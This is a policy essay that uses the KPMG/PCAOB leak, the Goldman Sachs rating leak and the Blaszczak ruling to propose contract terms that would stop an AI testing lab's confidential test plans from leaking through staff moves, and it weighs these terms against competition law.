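The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit American public companies. It inspects a sample of each firm's audits and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm, much as an AI lab hides its test questions. In one round it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts set out in the order.

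KPMG then hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before he left in April 2015, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria the PCAOB used to choose the audits. At lunch on his first day at KPMG, a senior partner, David Middendorf, asked him whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank. Sweet testified that Middendorf told him the next day to remember who paid him. Sweet handed over the list within days.

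The 2015 list came too late for KPMG to improve most of the audit files, because the firm had already locked all but two. But Sweet could tell partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which helped them prepare their answers. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the next year's choices. In April 2016, much as a tester might take company A's secrets to company B, he sent a colleague the PCAOB's confidential criticisms of a rival firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win another Spanish bank as a client.

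KPMG's later information came from people who still worked at the PCAOB. Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader there, leaked information to Sweet while seeking a job at KPMG, then joined the firm in August 2015. In March 2016 her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, who had just missed a promotion, phoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its audit reports, but its staff could still edit the files for 45 days. They reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. A partner told colleagues that this was routine work covering all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

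KPMG's checks of banks' allowances for bad loans had been a persistent weakness, but that year the PCAOB did not criticize them. OCCRP's *US SEC Suspends Former KPMG Partner* reports that early in 2017 Wada obtained the final list for the year and texted Holder, "I have the grocery list". Middendorf called the information "too good not to use".

A KPMG partner exposed the scheme. Sweet had warned her that an inspection was coming, and she suspected he was relying on confidential information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported them to the PCAOB. The PCAOB then inspected audits of ten other banks instead of the audits KPMG had known it would inspect, and found deficiencies in the work on bad loans in six of them.

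KPMG paid $50 million, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered cheating by KPMG auditors on training exams, so we can't tell from the amount how much KPMG would have paid for the leak alone. In a separate case, the PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. The SEC barred at least four of the five former KPMG staff from practising before it, according to Going Concern's *Two of the ‘KPMG 5’ Barred By the SEC Indefinitely*.

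All six people also faced criminal charges. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud (fraud carried out by electronic communication). The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free while they appealed. Holder pleaded guilty and served eight months.

### Goldman Sachs and the confidential bank rating

Rohit Bansal was the lead examiner of a bank for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank. In July 2014 he joined Goldman Sachs, which was advising the bank he had examined on a possible merger. He had signed the standard one-year promise for senior examiners not to take paid work from that bank, including as a consultant.

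Goldman's outside lawyers decided that this restriction ruled out only direct dealings with the bank. On Bansal's first day, his boss, Joseph Jiampietro, had him join an internal call about the bank. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), in which an administrative judge set out the evidence, describes what followed.

In August, Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of an unpublished Federal Reserve framework for judging how banks manage risk, and described it as highly confidential. Three days later, text from the framework appeared in a Goldman presentation to another bank. Jiampietro said he had never opened the attachments.

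On 23 September, after dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed, Bansal told Jiampietro that regulators would not raise the management score in the confidential rating of the bank he used to examine. A poor score could hold up the merger. The two men spoke by phone for ten minutes. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called the bank's chief financial officer, and they talked for an hour. Jiampietro denied passing on the rating, but the judge did not find his denial credible. The next day he shared the rating with colleagues at Goldman.

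Three days after the dinner, Bansal circulated another confidential document during an internal conference call, which led Goldman's legal and compliance staff to investigate. The firm fired both men a week later. According to WealthBriefing, a former co-worker at the New York Fed had given Bansal about 35 documents on about 20 occasions. Bansal and the co-worker, Jason Gross, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve Board (2015) barred Bansal from banking for life.

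Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and admitted failing to supervise Bansal properly, as Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs To Pay $50 Milion Fine To NY Regulator* reports. For three years it also could not accept new consulting work that required the regulator to share confidential information with it. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) fined Goldman another $36.3 million, ordered it to improve its controls and barred it from rehiring those involved.

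The case against Jiampietro took much longer. The Board sought a permanent ban and a fine of $337,500 in 2016, but had to start again with a new judge after the Supreme Court ruled, in another case, on how agencies must appoint their judges. In December 2021 the new judge found misconduct but left Jiampietro's intent to be decided at a hearing. Jiampietro accepted a permanent ban in April 2022 (Federal Reserve Board, 2022), seven and a half years after Goldman fired him.

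Jiampietro argued that the confidentiality rule covered only information that the Board had made available to the person holding it. The judge rejected this reading, which would have let people freely use information they had stolen. An AI lab can avoid the argument by stating that its restrictions cover confidential information no matter how a company or its staff obtained it.

### Blaszczak and whether a regulator's secrets are property

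The KPMG convictions did not last, because wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and an appeals court decided in a different case that a regulator's confidential plans are neither.

David Blaszczak, a former employee of the agency that runs the American health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, consulted for hedge funds. A friend still at the agency told him about planned cuts in the rates it paid for certain treatments. The funds used his tips to bet against the shares of companies that would lose money. A jury convicted Blaszczak, the friend and two fund partners of several offences, including wire fraud and converting government property.

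In 2020 the Supreme Court decided *Kelly v. United States*, about New Jersey officials who closed lanes to a bridge to punish a mayor. The Court held that a scheme to change a regulatory decision does not take the government's property, even if it wastes employees' time. The Justice Department then conceded that Blaszczak's property convictions could not stand. The Second Circuit agreed in *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022), with one judge dissenting. It reasoned that the health agency sells nothing and still controls a planned rule after someone leaks it. By contrast, a publisher that gathers news to sell can own its confidential information.

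In a July 2023 filing, the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, prosecutors conceded that the same reasoning covered the PCAOB's lists, which had value only for regulating auditors. The court let them drop the charges that December, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge vacated Holder's convictions in March 2024, after she had served her sentence. Sweet and the two other partners who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions overturned.

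Under the ruling, prosecutors would struggle to treat a public AI lab's plans for its next round of tests as property, because they closely resemble the PCAOB's inspection lists. Company A's training method has commercial value to A, so a scheme to obtain it from the lab might still count as fraud against A. Unreleased evaluation findings fall somewhere between the two. *Blaszczak* binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but the Justice Department has adopted a similar reading of the law. Prosecutors also dropped their case against an employee of the federal deposit insurer who took plans for winding up four banks in a crisis.

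The penalties on KPMG and Goldman stood. KPMG's rested on professional standards for auditors and Goldman's on banking law, and neither required the information to count as property. AI companies have no comparable professional rules about what they may learn from a lab's former staff, so the lab has to create those duties by contract or persuade lawmakers to create them.

### Colleagues who were still inside

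Sweet's stolen list was useful for only one inspection season. KPMG got the lists for 2016 and 2017 from Wada, who contacted Holder seven and 18 months after she left. Bansal learned the bank's rating two months after joining Goldman, from a meeting with people who still worked at the New York Fed. A cooling-off period lets old knowledge lose its value, but a friend still at the lab can supply new information in one phone call. A ten-month ban on Holder would have ended well before Wada passed her the second list.

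The lab therefore has to watch its current staff as well as its former ones. When Wada read out the 13 names in 2016, his job was to inspect a different audit firm. If an AI lab gave only the team testing B access to B's test plan, fewer people could leak it, and the lab could ask why anyone else had tried to open it. Current staff also need a simple rule for dinners with former colleagues. They can talk about anything except unpublished work, and must report any question about it.

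The PCAOB's replacement inspections suggest a way to detect a leak that leaves no other trace. A lab can keep a second set of unused questions and test a company's model on some questions from each set. If the model does much better on the set a former tester knew, the company may have benefited from a leak. But the fresh questions may be harder, so the lab should check whether other companies' models show a similar gap before it accuses anyone.

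In both cases, people at the hiring company noticed the leak before the regulator did because they were in the meetings and received the emails. To learn of a leak early, a lab needs the hiring company to be obliged to report it and to face consequences if it doesn't.

### Putting the duty on the hiring company

A 2006 UN bulletin on procurement staff already lets the organization suspend, bar or deregister a vendor that hires, makes an offer to or otherwise pays a former official in breach of the cooling-off rule. The UN must also tell all its vendors about the rule. UNICEF's general contract terms forbid a supplier to offer a job to a former official involved in its procurement until one year after that official has left. These sanctions help enforce the restrictions after officials leave and the UN can no longer discipline them, because a company that values its UN business will refuse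 to hire them until the ban ends.

An AI lab can put similar terms in its access agreements. The terms reported for METR's work at Anthropic cover redactions and publication, and hiring terms could go in the same document. Each term below addresses something that went wrong at KPMG or Goldman.

| Term | What the company promises | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of hires | To tell the lab when anyone who worked there in the last two years accepts a job, and which team they will join | A web search may find the move months later, and rarely the team |
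| A wall | To keep the recruit away from listed projects, including internal work that outsiders never see | Goldman's lawyers thought Bansal could work on the bank internally |
| No requests for secrets | Not to ask former or current lab staff for confidential information, and to report any that arrives | Middendorf questioned Sweet on his first day, and Jiampietro did not report Bansal's emails |
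| Certification | A senior executive and the recruit both confirm in writing, every six months, that the wall has held | Senior KPMG partners could leave the questions to others |
| Audit | An independent reviewer may check access logs, code records and membership of chat channels | KPMG disguised its review of the seven banks as routine work |
| Sanctions | To accept listed consequences for a breach, up to losing the right to have models tested | A company may otherwise treat a leak as the recruit's problem |

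Suppose the researcher from the earlier example joins B in June to study its chatbot's users, on condition that she stays away from the agents team until January. B tells the lab before she starts and blocks her account from the agents team's code and chat channels. In December the reviewer finds that someone added her to one of those channels in August. B has to remove her, keep a copy of what she wrote there and tell the lab. The lab can then judge whether she revealed anything about A, and warn A if she did.

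The reviewer would not learn what the recruit told an engineer working on AI agents over lunch. A wall between the recruit and the barred project works best if she and the people on that project have different managers and little reason to meet. That is hardly possible in a start-up with 15 staff, where it is more honest to bar her from joining the company for a short period than to promise a wall nobody can maintain.

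B will also object to an outsider reading its logs. The lab can agree to use an outside firm that B accepts, bind that firm to secrecy and ask it to report only whether the wall held and, if not, how it failed. Certification is cheaper, but it depends on people telling the truth. Two KPMG partners, for example, falsely denied in a written questionnaire that they had shared answers to training exams. A signed statement is still useful because an executive who has to sign it is more likely to ask questions first and cannot later claim not to have known about the restrictions.

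### Companies that never signed and tests the lab needs

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A start-up that has never asked for testing can hire the researcher without notice, and so can a foreign developer with no ties to the lab. These employers may gain the most from A's secrets. The UN rule covers companies seeking UN business as well as existing suppliers. A government could likewise make the hiring terms a condition of selling AI to any public body, which would cover more developers than the lab's own agreements. Only legislation could cover the rest, and it would have little effect on companies abroad.

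A more serious weakness of the sanction is that a public lab can't replace a leading developer's next model, whereas the UN can usually buy vehicles or software from someone else. If the lab stops testing B's models because B broke the hiring terms, the public loses the tests, and B may be glad to avoid them. Anthropic has declined to let AISI test one model before release. A threat to end voluntary testing is therefore believable only if B wants the tests more than the lab does.

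The lab should start with penalties that hurt B but let the testing continue. It could stop giving B an early look at draft findings, or refuse to deal with the team that took in the recruit. It could also announce that B broke its promise, without revealing the secret. New York's regulator used this kind of penalty when it barred Goldman from one line of consulting for three years but continued to regulate it. A fixed payment for each breach would be simpler, but a court may not enforce a sum big enough for a large AI company to notice.

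Companies have a reason to accept these terms. The lab's staff know B's secrets as well as A's, and B can hardly ask for A to be bound if it refuses to be bound itself. The lab can strengthen that incentive by telling each company which competitors have signed. A company that hires few former testers gives up very little by signing, but one that has built its safety team from them will resist.

### When a hiring clause becomes a no-poach deal

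Competition law limits how far these terms can go. In a no-poach agreement, employers promise not to recruit each other's staff, which keeps pay down and makes it harder for people to change jobs. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other technology companies abandon such agreements. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a no-poach agreement. A restriction that supports a legitimate joint project can be lawful if it is no broader than the project needs.

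A public lab and an AI company compete for the same researchers, so a clause forbidding B to hire anyone from the lab would closely resemble a no-poach deal. The lab's public status may protect it from competition law, but that doesn't necessarily protect B. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California court also refused to enforce a no-hire clause because it was too broad. A consulting firm had made a client promise not to hire any of its employees for a year after the consulting contract ended, and the client hired one who had never worked on its project. The court left open whether a narrower clause, covering only employees who had worked on the client's project, would be valid.

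The risk is greater if the companies write the terms together. Suppose A, B and a third developer agree with the lab that none of them will hire its testers for a year. A researcher who wants to leave then cannot get an offer from any of the three, and a court could treat the lab as the go-between in a deal among competitors. The lab should draft the terms itself and sign a separate agreement with each company. It should not promise in return not to hire that company's staff, since it needs to recruit them.

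Wherever possible, the clause should restrict what the recruit works on, and it should cover only people who had access to the listed projects. If the lab has decided that someone needs a ten-month employer ban, the agreement can require B to respect the ban but should not let A or B extend it. The hiring company should notify only the lab. With a shared register, each company could see whom its rivals were recruiting, and A could use it to discourage others from hiring the tester who had found the most flaws in A's model.
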